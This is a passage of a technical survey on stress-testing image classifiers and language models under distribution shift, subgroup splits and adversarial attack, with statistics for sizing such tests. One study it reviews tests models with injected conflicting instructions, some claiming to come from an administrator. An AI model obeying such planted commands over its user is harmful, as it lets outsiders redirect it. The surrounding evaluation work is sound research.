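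For most shifts, a tester can predict robust accuracy under shift from robust accuracy on ordinary data, because the two are related almost linearly ($R^2$ above 0.9). Ordinary *accuracy* had no clear relation to robust accuracy under shift on CIFAR-10, so it can't be used instead. The prediction is less reliable for noise, fog and contrast changes, and the models that depart from the line are mostly the best ones, which a buyer is most likely to be considering.

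Li and colleagues extend the lines to a hypothetical model with 100% robust accuracy on ordinary data. Its predicted robust accuracy under shift is 66% for CIFAR-10 and 43% for ImageNet, which suggests that progress on the usual leaderboard won't be enough to make models robust under shift. No current model is close to 100%, so this extrapolates far beyond the data. The slopes are stronger evidence. On ImageNet, ten more points of robust accuracy on ordinary images bring only about one more point on images in fog.

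### Subgroups combined with attack

Two groups can have equal accuracy and still differ in how easily an attacker can cause errors. Using the distance $d(x, E)$ from an input to the nearest error, the robust accuracy of group $g$ is

$$R_g(\epsilon) = P\big[d(x,E) > \epsilon \mid x \in g\big]$$

Suppose a face classifier is right on 90% of the photographs in each of two groups. An attacker who stays within $\epsilon$ can cause errors on another 10% of the photographs in the first group and another 40% in the second, so robust accuracy is 80% and 50%. An ordinary subgroup test would find no gap, but the attack creates one of 30 points, which is the interaction. Nanda and colleagues called such a difference "robustness bias" in 2020.

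Croce and colleagues compared robustness across the ten classes of CIFAR-10. In general, classes with higher ordinary accuracy also had higher robust accuracy. Deer were an exception. Their accuracy fell unusually far when the attack was limited in how much it could change each colour value ($\ell_\infty$), but not when it was limited in the total change ($\ell_2$). A group's weakness under attack can therefore depend on the threat model, and a tester who tries only one may miss the weakness or mistake it for a general one.

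Croce and colleagues also measured how unequal robust accuracy is across classes, using the relative standard deviation (the standard deviation across classes divided by the average). More robust models had lower values, and they conclude that improving robustness reduces disparities.

That conclusion depends partly on dividing the standard deviation by the average. If the standard deviation stays at 12 points while average robust accuracy rises from 40% to 60%, the relative standard deviation falls from 0.30 to 0.20. Comparing models with about the same average avoids this problem. In one such comparison, the training method MART had noticeably larger disparities than other methods with robust accuracy around 57%. So the training method can affect the gap between classes separately from average robustness.

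This result doesn't necessarily contradict Hesse and colleagues, who found lower class balance after adversarial training, because the two studies made different comparisons. Hesse and colleagues compared adversarially trained models with ordinary ones on unattacked images, while Croce and colleagues compared adversarially trained models with one another under attack. Adversarial training could make classes less equal, and better versions of it could then undo some of the damage.

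Classes are convenient to use as groups because every test image already has a class label, but they are a poor substitute for groups of people. A class can be hard to classify because it resembles another class, so class results don't show whether a medical model is easier to attack on photographs of darker skin. Testing that requires images labeled by skin type and an attack on each image.

### Subgroups combined with shift

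A model's accuracy can fall at a new hospital for two reasons, which an overall score does not separate. The model may do worse on each group of patients, and the hospital may treat more patients from the groups on which the model was already weak.

If group A in the interaction example makes up 90% of patients at the first hospital and 50% at the second, overall accuracy falls from 94.8% to 84.0%, a loss of 10.8 points. If the second hospital had the same mix of patients as the first, its overall accuracy would be 88.8%. The model's poorer performance within the groups therefore accounts for 6.0 points of the loss, and the change in the mix accounts for the other 4.8.

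Before the move, a developer could have predicted only a small part of this loss. With the accuracies measured at the first hospital, an equal mix of the two groups would give 94.0%, a loss of 0.8 points. The new mix lowers accuracy by as much as 4.8 points because the model has also become much worse on group B. A developer would need labelled data from the new site to find that out.

The gap between the groups also grows from 2 points at the first hospital to 12 at the second. A developer who had balanced the model's accuracy across the groups at the first hospital would have no evidence that it would stay balanced at the second. Even if the gap stays small, the model may have become less accurate for both groups by the same amount.

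The standard score of FMoW-WILDS, the satellite image test, combines distribution shift with subgroup analysis, because it is the worst region's accuracy in later years. The score is useful for detecting a weak region, but it doesn't measure the interaction, which is whether the shift reduces accuracy more in some regions than in others. To calculate that, a tester would also need each region's accuracy in the earlier years, and would have to follow the same region over time, because the worst region may change after the shift. Miller and colleagues found a close relation between ordinary accuracy and this score, so better models also tended to do better in their worst region, but this doesn't mean that all regions lost the same amount of accuracy.

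### All three at once

None of these tests combines distribution shift, subgroup analysis and adversarial attack. OODRobustBench applies attacks under shift but does not report results by group. The class comparison by Croce and colleagues reports results by group under attack, but only on unshifted images. FMoW-WILDS reports results by group under shift but does not include attacks.

Testing two groups on images from two sources, with and without an attack, gives eight accuracies. A tester could use these to calculate the interaction between shift and attack for each group, then compare the two results. A large difference would mean that combining shift and attack is especially harmful to one group, even if each pair of probes looks harmless when averaged over the third.

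A tester could fill this grid for classes by sorting saved outcomes from OODRobustBench, whose shifted test sets use the same classes as the original data. To fill it for groups of people, the tester would need group labels, which are missing, for both the ordinary and the shifted data. The tester would also need enough examples in the smallest of the eight cells to tell a real interaction from noise.

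## What do stress tests show about current language and multimodal models?

Language models answer written questions on almost any subject, and multimodal models also accept images. They are harder to stress test than the classifiers in earlier sections. Their developers usually keep the training data secret, so a tester can't tell which inputs are shifted, and the training data may include the test questions. The models also write their own replies, so they can decline to answer, which most scoring rules count as an error even when it is the right response.

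### Shift without known training data

HELM left out tests of distribution shift partly because models' training data were secret. Without knowing what a model has seen, testers cannot reliably guess which inputs are new to it. A model trained on web pages, for example, has probably seen plenty of badly typed text, even though a question full of typing errors looks unusual next to a polished exam question. Testers therefore usually edit published questions and compare the scores on the original and edited versions. This measures how much the wording matters, but not how the model would do on material unlike anything in its training.

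Even that comparison is ambiguous if the published questions were in the model's training data. Suppose a model gets 90% of them right and 75% of the edited versions. It may have memorised some of the originals, which would make the 90% too high, or the edits may cause it to fail on questions it could otherwise solve.

*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition whose data could help separate these explanations. It has 180 olympiad-level mathematics problems, half of which have never appeared on the internet. Mathematicians turn the problems into templates. In one, the side lengths of a triangle are variables and a short program calculates the answer, so the organisers can generate as many variants as they like. If a model does worse on variants than on the original problems, but only when the originals were published, memorisation is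 the likely cause. If it also does worse on variants of unpublished problems, its method probably doesn't carry over to new numbers (or the new numbers make the problems harder). The paper reports that such variants can mislead recent models, including GPT 5.2.

### Medical questions without their images

*The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, Microsoft Research, 2025) reports six stress tests of six models. Most of the questions came from two medical journals, the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*. Each question has a short case description, one or more images and a list of possible answers. The first test removed the images from 743 NEJM questions and 1,141 JAMA questions. The table shows accuracy for five of the models. The sixth, DeepSeek-VL2, did poorly with and without images.

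| | NEJM, with images | NEJM, without | JAMA, with images | JAMA, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9% | 67.6% | 86.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% | 65.0% | 84.8% | 74.9% |
| o3 | 80.9% | 67.0% | 84.8% | 82.7% |
| o4-mini | 75.9% | 66.5% | 80.5% | 78.4% |
| GPT-4o | 66.9% | 37.3% | 69.9% | 68.9% |

A model that uses the images should do worse without them, so a drop here isn't a fault in itself. Clinicians judged most JAMA questions solvable from the text, which explains the small drops on that set. The models still got surprisingly many NEJM questions right without the images.

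For the second test, the team selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed need the image. Many ask only "What is the diagnosis?" and offer five options, so guessing should give 20% accuracy. The third test reordered the options in the same questions.

| | With images | With images, reordered | Without images | Without images, reordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66.3% | 70.9% | 37.7% | 32.0% |
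| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.4% | 70.3% | 37.1% | 33.1% |
| o3 | 61.7% | 64.0% | 37.7% | 31.4% |
| o4-mini | 58.9% | 55.4% | 33.7% | 33.7% |
| GPT-4o | 46.3% | 46.9% | 3.4% | 0.6% |

GPT-5 answered 66 of 175 questions (38%) correctly without images, while guessing would get about 35 (20%) right. The margin of error is about seven percentage points, so luck can't explain the result. Gu and colleagues suggest that the models may have memorised some questions, many of which are public, or learned which diagnoses tend to be correct.

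The prompts told the models to reply only with one of the options, but GPT-4o often refused and said that it could not see an image. The scoring counted each refusal as an error, so its 3.4% score arguably reflects the best behaviour in the table. The other models may have guessed because the prompt asked for an answer, so the test doesn't show that they would invent a diagnosis if they were allowed to say that the image was missing.

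The evidence from reordering is weak. Without images, GPT-5 answered ten fewer questions correctly after reordering, which Gu and colleagues take as a sign that models rely on the position or format of the answers. With images, it answered eight more correctly, which they say is probably random variation. The two changes are nearly the same size, so the drop could be random too.

In the fourth test, the team replaced wrong options with options from unrelated questions. As they replaced more options, from none to four, GPT-5's accuracy without images fell step by step from 37.7% to 20.0%, which is chance level. With images it rose from 66.3% to 90.9%, presumably because irrelevant options are easy to rule out. When a question says only "What is the diagnosis?", it differs from other questions mainly in its options. A model that had memorised the question might recognise it by them, and the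 fall to chance fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

The team also tried replacing one wrong option with "Unknown". This is arguably the correct answer without an image, but the team still counted only the original diagnosis as correct. GPT-5's accuracy rose by about five points, as one would expect if it ignored "Unknown" and chose among the other four options. The study describes a gain for all models, but o3's accuracy fell by 3.4 points.

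### Swapping the image

In the fifth test, the team replaced the image in each of 40 NEJM questions with one that matched a wrong option, which made that option the correct answer.

| | Original image | Swapped image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83.3% | 51.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.8% | 47.5% |
| o3 | 76.7% | 52.5% |
| o4-mini | 71.7% | 37.5% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 41.7% |

GPT-5 chose the new correct answer about half the time, so it made some use of the new images. If it had ignored them and repeated its old answers, it would have scored close to zero.

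The size of the drop is uncertain. Treating the two scores as independent samples of 40 questions gives a margin of about 19 points around GPT-5's 31.7-point loss. (All the scores are multiples of 1/120, so each question probably counted three times, but repeated use of a question adds less information than a new one.)

The cause is also unclear. The new images came from an internet search, and Gu and colleagues acknowledge that some may be harder to interpret than the originals. In one of their examples, the new image was meant to show a cerebral aneurysm, but all five models answered "Paget disease", which was neither the old answer nor the new one. This suggests a misleading image more than a memorised answer. In another, four of the five models kept the original diagnosis after the swap, as expected if they had memorised it.

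A useful control would be to replace each image with a different picture of the *same* disease. If accuracy fell just as much, the cause would be unfamiliar or harder images rather than the models' failure to revise their answers.

The sixth test examined the models' explanations. Asking for step-by-step reasoning on about 100 questions lowered accuracy for every model except o4-mini. Some correct answers also came with false explanations, such as descriptions of features that weren't in the image. The researchers selected these examples, so they don't show how common the problem is.

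### Brittlebench

Most users supply the image but may type carelessly. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, tested this kind of variation on six sets of multiple-choice questions in general knowledge, science, logic and mathematics. They made four groups of edits:

- Word-level edits add typing errors or spaces, remove small words such as "the", or join and split words.
- Padding adds spaces, quotation marks or blank lines before and after the question.
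- Augmentation adds a role for the model to play, an emotional phrase or an explanatory rewording.
- Paraphrases reword the question.

An AI judge checked 2,400 examples of the four riskiest edits and found only five that had lost information needed for the answer. Human annotators mostly agreed with the judge on a smaller sample.

The table shows ordinary accuracy and the largest loss in points from any single edit in each group, averaged over the six sets of questions. "B" stands for billions of parameters.

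| | Ordinary accuracy | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0% | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 78.5% | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7% | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

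The headline loss of about 21 points comes from Llama 3.1 8B when quotation marks surround the question. The largest losses for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 are less than half as big. Some of Llama's loss may be unrelated to its knowledge. When the prompt also contained worked examples, quotation marks lowered Llama's accuracy to 10.7%, well below the accuracy of random guessing on questions with four or five options. The scoring program accepts an answer only inside a particular marker, so the model probably often failed to reply in the required format.

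GPT-5's scores also need to be read with caution, because Romanou and colleagues ran it with minimal reasoning. It was less accurate on the unedited questions than Qwen 3 8B, a much smaller model. It lost 9.3 points on word-level edits, with a confidence interval of 4.1 to 17.2 that overlaps with every other model's. The typing errors were also heavy, since each word had a 50% chance of being altered. The results therefore show that badly typed questions lowered the accuracy of all these models, but they don't rank the models reliably or estimate the loss from ordinary typing.

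Small losses can still change a leaderboard. A single edit changed the order of the six open models in 63% of comparisons.

Edits that look harmless can also lower a model's score for trivial reasons. On a coding test, word-level edits reduced Qwen 3 32B's accuracy from 37.2% to 0.9%, because models copied the broken words into their programs, which then failed to run.

The team also applied pairs of edits to Qwen 3 8B. Some pairs lowered its accuracy by up to about 45 points, and the order of the edits affected the result. As with the chained edits in TextFlint, such a loss counts as an interaction only if it is larger than expected from the two separate losses.

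### How much of the variation comes from wording?

Romanou and colleagues also divide the variation in a model's results into a part due to the questions and a part due to the edits. Let $Y$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let $p_i$ be the share of versions of question $i$ that the model answers correctly. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \mathrm{Var}(p_i) + \mathbb{E}\big[p_i(1-p_i)\big]$$

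The first term is large if some questions are consistently harder than others, and the second is large if whether the model answers a question correctly depends on the edit. The brittleness score is the second term divided by the total. It was about a half for most of the open models and a little over a quarter for the two commercial ones. Because each model answered each version of a question only once, the second term also includes any randomness in the model's replies.

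This score can rise just because a model becomes more accurate. Suppose two models each give inconsistent answers to 10% of questions, getting half the versions of each one right. On the remaining 90%, the first model always gets 50% of all questions right and 40% wrong, while the second always gets all of them right. The second term is 0.025 for both, but the total variance is 0.2475 for the first model and 0.0475 for the second. Their brittleness scores are therefore 10% and 53%, even though their answers depend on the wording for the same share of questions.

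### Graded stress and questions with no answer

Brittlebench mostly applies each edit at one strength. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) used five increasing levels of strength. The study used a language model to make seven kinds of changes to 100 school mathematics problems, and 4,473 tests remained after automatic checks. The table shows each model's collapse point, the first level at which its accuracy falls below 80% of its accuracy on the unedited problems.

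| Kind of change | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | None | None | None | None |
| Misspellings and other noise | None | None | None | 2 |
| Formatting | None | None | None | None |
| Irrelevant sentences | None | None | 1 | None |
| Extra background | None | None | 3 | None |
| Conflicting instructions | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Unanswerable question | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |

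The two strongest models, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, performed well despite every change to the wording, format and background. All four models tested did very badly when given conflicting instructions, which ranged from mild suggestions to commands that claimed to come from an administrator. The study counts only the original answer as correct, which is reasonable if the added command represents an attack but may not be if a user wants to override the first instruction.

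The unanswerable questions test whether a model recognises that it should not give a number. Their five levels are different kinds of question and not increasing doses:

| Why the question has no answer | Average score, range across the models |
|---|---|
| Essential information is missing | 0.92–0.95 |
| It relies on invented evidence | 0.78–0.90 |
| The value is not yet knowable | 0.36–0.74 |
| It concerns something that doesn't exist | 0.33–0.67 |
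| Its premise is impossible | 0.07–0.47 |

A score of 1 means that the model clearly rejected the question, and 0 means that it answered with confidence. On impossible premises, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini scored 0.07 to 0.08. Phi-4-mini, the weakest at mathematics, scored much higher, at 0.47, although Golsefid describes the failure as shared by every model.

The prompt may have encouraged some failures, since it asked for a final number, much as the medical prompts asked for one of the options. GPT-4o mini also judged these replies, including its own, and no people checked a sample. The collapse point is a poor summary here as well, because it compares the ability to reject bad questions with the ability to solve good ones. The score needed to avoid a collapse therefore depends on a model's accuracy on ordinary problems, and is at least 0.78 for o4-mini but only 0.58 for Phi-4-mini.

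### Are newer models less brittle or only more accurate?

Gu and colleagues argue that newer models may be at least as brittle as older ones, despite their higher scores. They support this with a robustness score that averages the results of their first five tests. Applying their formula to the published accuracies gives about 0.83 for GPT-5 and 0.95 for GPT-4o.

This score is a weak basis for the claim. It falls when a model loses accuracy without images, and also when a model stays above chance without them on questions that need them. A model that guessed at random would lose no accuracy in any of the five tests and would score about 1. GPT-4o similarly had little accuracy to lose in the image-swap test. GPT-5 lost 31.7 points in that test but was still ten points more accurate than GPT-4o on the swapped images.

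Llama 3.1 70B and its successor, Llama 3.3 70B, allow a closer comparison because they have the same size and nearly the same ordinary accuracy. In Brittlebench, the newer model lost less under padding (6.7 points versus 10.5) and augmentation (1.9 versus 5.3), but slightly more under word-level edits. The averages cover only six sets of questions, so this is modest evidence that newer models handle formatting and distracting context better, and the results don't show the same improvement for typing errors.

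Reasoning before answering seems to help mainly by making the model more accurate overall. When Romanou and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.5 to reason step by step, the accuracy it lost to the most harmful word-level edits fell from 2.79 to 2.38 points. But the edits raised its error rate by about a third in both cases, from 8.0% to 10.8% without reasoning and from 7.0% to 9.4% with it.

A model can look more brittle when its replies are restricted. In *Prompt PerturbAItions*, Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026) added one word to the end of 900 questions and limited each reply to one token. A random word such as "banana" lowered GPT-5-nano's accuracy from 64.7% to 60.3% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 59.1% to 45.9%. When the models could answer freely, the effects were smaller and mostly not statistically significant.

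In tests so far, stronger models handle formatting changes and irrelevant text better, but they still lose accuracy on badly typed questions and show no clear advantage in rejecting impossible ones. These results cover models that have since been replaced. In September 2026, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, so the measured losses may not apply to the newest systems.

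### Dialect, language and stated identity

Subgroup tests of language models often compare answers to the same question in two dialects. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) takes questions that a model answered correctly in Standard American English and rewrites them in other varieties. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the three models tested got 84.4% to 92.3% of these questions right in African American English and 89.3% to 95.2% in Chicano English.

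The starting score is 100% by construction, so any changed answer lowers it. A model that was sensitive to any rewording, not dialect in particular, would show a similar pattern. To isolate the effect of dialect, a tester could also reword the questions within Standard American English and compare the two drops in score.

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) includes a control of this kind. Six models, including Gemma 3, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.1 70B, label posts as positive or negative, and the comparison keeps only posts that a model labels the same way in two African American English versions. For 13% to 48% of those posts, depending on the model, the Standard American English version got a different label. This doesn't show which label was right, but it is better evidence of an effect of dialect than a comparison without a control.

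One possible cause of the accuracy gap between the dialects is that models split unfamiliar spellings into more tokens. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) tested this by feeding the text to nine models one character at a time. The gap widened in five models and narrowed in four, so token splitting doesn't seem to explain it by itself.

Models' answers can also depend on what users say about themselves. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers put short user biographies before factual questions. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B, all of which now have successors, were less accurate for users with less education, weaker English or a home outside the United States. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) found that Llama 3 and Qwen 3 changed their answers with the user's ethnicity and gender, though it didn't measure whether the answers were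 wrong.

Medical studies combine subgroup analysis with edits to the question. *Beyond Accuracy: Counterfactual Fragility and Demographic Bias in Clinical Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) added statements about the patient's demographic group to clinical questions without changing the medical facts. The answer changed in 1,097 of 5,400 comparisons (20.3%). OpenBioLLM changed more than 60% of its answers for several of the statements, while MedGemma was the most stable on average. According to the study, the statements were deliberately artificial, so the results don't show how often this would happen in practice.

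A model's answer can change without bias, because demographic facts can be medically relevant and almost any added text can change some answers. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) contains 800 clinical descriptions, including versions with the patient's gender swapped or removed, and compares models' treatment decisions with those of human readers. Its analysis suggested that these edits affected models more than people. *Compared to What?* (2026) repeated the analysis with ordinary paraphrases as a baseline and adjusted for how much of the text each edit changed. The effect of the gender edits was then statistically indistinguishable from that of paraphrasing. In the dialect control described above, however, most of the disagreement remained, so testers can't assume that group effects are only sensitivity to wording.

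People's answers are another useful baseline. In one triage task in *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), clinicians were right on 80.6% of decisions after the researchers removed the patient's gender from the descriptions, compared with 81.8% for GPT-4o and 49.7% for a DeepSeek model. We would also need the scores on the unedited descriptions to attribute any of these errors to the removal.

*Uncovering inequalities in new knowledge learning by large language models* (2025) comes close to combining a subgroup test with an adversarial one. It gave GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B false information in different languages. After one pass of training, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was around 40% in English and 5% in Turkmen. This gap alone doesn't measure an interaction, because the model may have been weaker in Turkmen from the start.

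## How should a combined test be sized and its results summed up?

Every accuracy in a combined test is an estimate from a limited number of examples, and each cell that a tester adds to the grid leaves fewer examples for the others. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises testers to print a standard error beside every score. (This is Evan Miller of Anthropic, not the Miller who compared ordinary and shifted accuracy.) For $n$ independent examples marked right or wrong, an accuracy $A$ has the standard error

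$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)}{n}}$$

and the 95% margin is 1.96 times as large.

Suppose a tester wants results for eight subgroups under five shifts and three levels of attack, counting ordinary data as one of the shifts and "no attack" as one of the levels. That makes 120 combinations, or cells. If each cell needs fresh data, a test set of 10,000 examples leaves about 83 per cell, and an accuracy of 90% has a margin of error of about 6.5 points. Reducing the margin to two points would take about 865 examples per cell, or roughly 104,000 in total.

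Differences between cells are even less certain. With 83 examples in each cell, if accuracy falls from 90% in one cell to 86% in another, that four-point loss has a margin of almost ten points. An interaction combines four cells, so its margin is wider still. In the earlier example, group B lost 15 points under shift and group A lost 5, which is an interaction of ten points. Its margin would be about 13 points at the same cell size, so the test could easily miss it.

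### Reusing the same examples

A tester can apply noise, blur and attacks to existing photographs, so adding these conditions requires only more computing. If the tester applies every shift and attack to the same 10,000 images, each of the eight subgroups has 1,250 examples in every condition (assuming equal groups), and the margin of error at 90% accuracy shrinks to 1.7 percentage points.

Even when a tester reuses examples, testing a shift to a new hospital requires new patients, and altering the images of a group of 100 people doesn't add people to the group. The remedy for a rare group is to collect extra examples from it, then give them less weight when calculating aggregate accuracy.

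Reused examples also allow a more precise comparison, because the tester can look at what happened to each one. Let $b$ be the share of examples that go from right to wrong under a perturbation, and $c$ the share that go from wrong to right. The loss in accuracy is $b - c$, with the standard error

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{b + c - (b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Examples with the same result in both conditions add nothing to $b + c$, so an easy image that the model always gets right adds no noise. Suppose that 6% of a group's 1,250 images go from right to wrong and 2% go from wrong to right. Accuracy then falls by four points, with a margin of error of 1.6 points. A tester who used separate images for the two conditions would need about 3,350 in each to get the same margin.

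The usual significance test for such pairs is McNemar's test, which *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) uses to check whether a modified language model has lost accuracy. The test ignores the unchanged examples and treats each flip as a coin toss. The example has 75 harmful flips and 25 helpful ones. A fair coin gives 75 or more heads in 100 tosses less than once in a million tries, so the loss is very unlikely to be due to chance. The paper also pools the flips from several tasks into one test, which can reveal a loss too small to show in any single task.

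McNemar's test detects only a net change and misses flips that cancel out, so the tester should report the number of flips in each direction. *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026) does this for models that read breast X-rays. Shuffling the answer options caused a significant net change in seven of eight combinations of model and task, with a loss of up to 24.8 points. Robust accuracy can't exceed ordinary accuracy, so every flip under attack goes the same way and the test is pointless.

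*What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) sorts image pairs into five states: two kinds of flip, one state in which the model is right both times, and two in which it is wrong both times. Only the flips change accuracy, but the model's confidence may still change in the other three states.

The same formula tells a tester how many pairs to collect. For an 80% chance of detecting a true loss $d$ at the 5% level, the number is roughly

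$$n \approx (1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\frac{b + c - d^2}{d^2}$$

With the flip rates above and $d = 0.04$, this gives about 384 pairs. The tester has to estimate $b + c$ beforehand, for instance from a small pilot test.

### Related examples and changing answers

A model's results on 15 versions of the same image are not independent. A tester who averages a group's score over all 15 conditions has 18,750 results from 1,250 images. If the model's answers always agreed across the versions of an image, the true standard error would be that of 1,250 examples, almost four times what the formula for independent results gives for 18,750.

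Miller measured this effect on tests of Anthropic's models. DROP has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and allowing for the shared passages tripled the standard error. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages, the standard error nearly doubled. On a third test, RACE-H, it rose by only 10%, so the size of the correction is hard to guess. Resampling whole questions or photographs, together with all their versions, is an easy way to get the correction right, and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this with paraphrases.

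Language models add another source of noise, since they can answer the same question differently each time. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates this prediction noise from data noise, which comes from having one set of questions and not another. Asking each question several times and averaging the scores reduces only the first kind. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, these are the smallest differences between two typical models that would count as significant:

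| Comparison | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|
| Unpaired | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over repeated answers | 8 points |
| Paired | 8 points |
| Paired and averaged | 2–4 points |

The two methods work much better together than separately. Pairing removes much of the noise from the choice of questions, leaving mostly prediction noise, which averaging can reduce. A few repeats give most of the benefit. In Miller's example, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from zero to one across questions, two answers per question cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds in that example.

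### Six false alarms in 120 tests

Testing many cells is likely to produce false alarms, even when each estimate is precise. If no cell has a real fault and the tester checks all 120 at the 5% level, about six will still look significant. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 99.8%.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. A cell counts as significant only if its p-value is below about 0.0004, and the margin grows from 1.96 to about 3.53 standard errors. At 90% accuracy, this margin is 11.6 points with 83 examples per cell. With 1,250 examples it is three points, which would be acceptable for many tests. The number of pairs needed to detect the four-point loss rises from 384 to about 940. Bonferroni's correction is stricter than necessary when the cells share examples, because their errors tend to occur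 together.

The Benjamini-Hochberg method is milder and limits the share of flagged cells that are false alarms. The tester sorts the 120 p-values from smallest to largest, compares the $k$-th with a limit of $0.05k/120$, and flags every cell up to the last one whose p-value is below its limit. If the tests are independent, at most 5% of the flagged cells are false alarms on average. This suits a search for weaknesses that will be rechecked on new data. Bonferroni seems safer for deciding whether to reject a model.

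Naming the important cells in advance makes the correction much less strict. A tester who commits to three cells before seeing any results divides the 5% by three instead of 120, and can still publish the other 117 as leads to follow up. This matters more as the tester combines more attributes. *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy* (2025) points out that the number of subgroups grows exponentially with the number of attributes, while the number of examples in each shrinks. Five yes-or-no attributes, for example, define 32 combinations.

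### Why the lowest score looks too low

Measured worst-group accuracy tends to be lower than the true value, because the lowest of many noisy scores is usually one that chance has pushed down. If a model is truly 90% accurate on each of 20 groups and the test has 100 examples per group, each group's score has a standard error of three points. The lowest score will be about 84% on average and the highest about 95%, so the test will show a gap of about 11 points between groups on which the model is equally accurate. With 1,000 examples per group, the lowest score would average about 88%.

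*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) found the same upward bias in all six summaries of group differences that it examined, including the gap between the best and worst groups. In its simulations, dividing 5,000 people evenly into more groups made the differences look larger, even when the model performed equally well on everyone. A company that sorts its users into 15 age bands and 40 languages could therefore conclude that language is the bigger problem only because it has more categories.

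For the variance between groups, the bias has an exact formula. If $Y_k$ is the measured score of group $k$, $\mu_k$ its true accuracy and $\sigma_k$ its standard error, then with $K$ groups

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y)\big] = \mathrm{Var}(\mu) + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\sigma_k^2$$

The tester can estimate the variance due to sampling error and subtract it from the observed variance. If 20 group scores have a standard deviation of five points and each has a standard error of three points, the true standard deviation is about $\sqrt{25 - 9} = 4$ points.

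A confidence interval for this estimate is harder to calculate. A common method, the bootstrap, repeatedly draws new samples from the test data and recalculates the estimate, but the redrawing adds more noise. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups of 50 people with a true accuracy of 80% in every group, so the true variance between groups was zero. In 1,000 repetitions, ordinary 95% bootstrap intervals never contained zero, and neither did intervals with the correction above. When the researchers also subtracted the noise from redrawing, 99.7% of the intervals contained zero.

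The choice of interval method can change the conclusion. On census data, an ordinary interval suggested that a model's ability to recognise high earners clearly varied by race and age. The corrected intervals included zero, but this doesn't show that the model treated the groups equally. The smallest age group made up 0.1% of a test set of fewer than 15,000 people, which is too few for a precise estimate.

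A permutation test is a good way to check whether the lowest group score could be due to chance. The tester shuffles the group labels many times and records the *lowest* group score after each shuffle, a small change to the method D'Amour and colleagues used for skin types. Suppose the worst of the 20 groups scores 82%. A single group with a true accuracy of 90% would score that badly about 1% of the time. But at least one of 20 such groups would do so in about 18% of test sets, so the result is unremarkable.

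Other remedies are meant to improve the estimate of the worst group's accuracy. The tester can find the worst group on half the data and measure its accuracy on the other half, which removes the bias but leaves fewer examples for each step. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) suggests using several of the worst groups instead of only one. This makes the estimate steadier but doesn't remove the bias. The average of the lowest three of the 20 equal groups would still be between 85% and 86%.

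Pooling pulls every group's score toward the overall average, and pulls noisy scores further. With a true standard deviation of $\tau$ between groups, a group keeps the fraction $\tau^2/(\tau^2 + \sigma_k^2)$ of its distance from the average. In the example with $\tau = 4$ and $\sigma_k = 3$, that is 64%, so a group that scored 80% when the average was 90% gets a pooled estimate of 83.6%. The pooled estimate is usually closer to the truth, but a group with only ten examples and the same score would get about 88.5%, so pooling hides possible problems in the groups with the least data. I would not accept a pooled score without the raw score and the group's size next to it.

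### Two models and several winners

Even with perfect measurements, the tester still has to compare models that fail in different ways. Here are two invented models with their accuracies in percent:

| | Clean | Shifted | Worst group | Attacked | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 92 | 80 | 70 | 10 | 63.0 | 47.6 | 10 |
| Model B | 80 | 64 | 58 | 44 | 61.5 | 60.1 | 44 |

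A has the higher arithmetic mean, but B has the higher geometric mean and the higher minimum. Only A meets a requirement of at least 65% on the worst group.

Each of these rules involves a judgment about how much each condition should count. The arithmetic mean lets A make up for a collapse under attack with good results elsewhere, and a small change in the weights would reverse the ranking. With equal weights, the attack counts for 25% of the total, but if it counted for more than about 28%, with the rest shared equally, B would win. The minimum ignores everything except the attack, so A could lose 50 points on clean images without any effect on its score.

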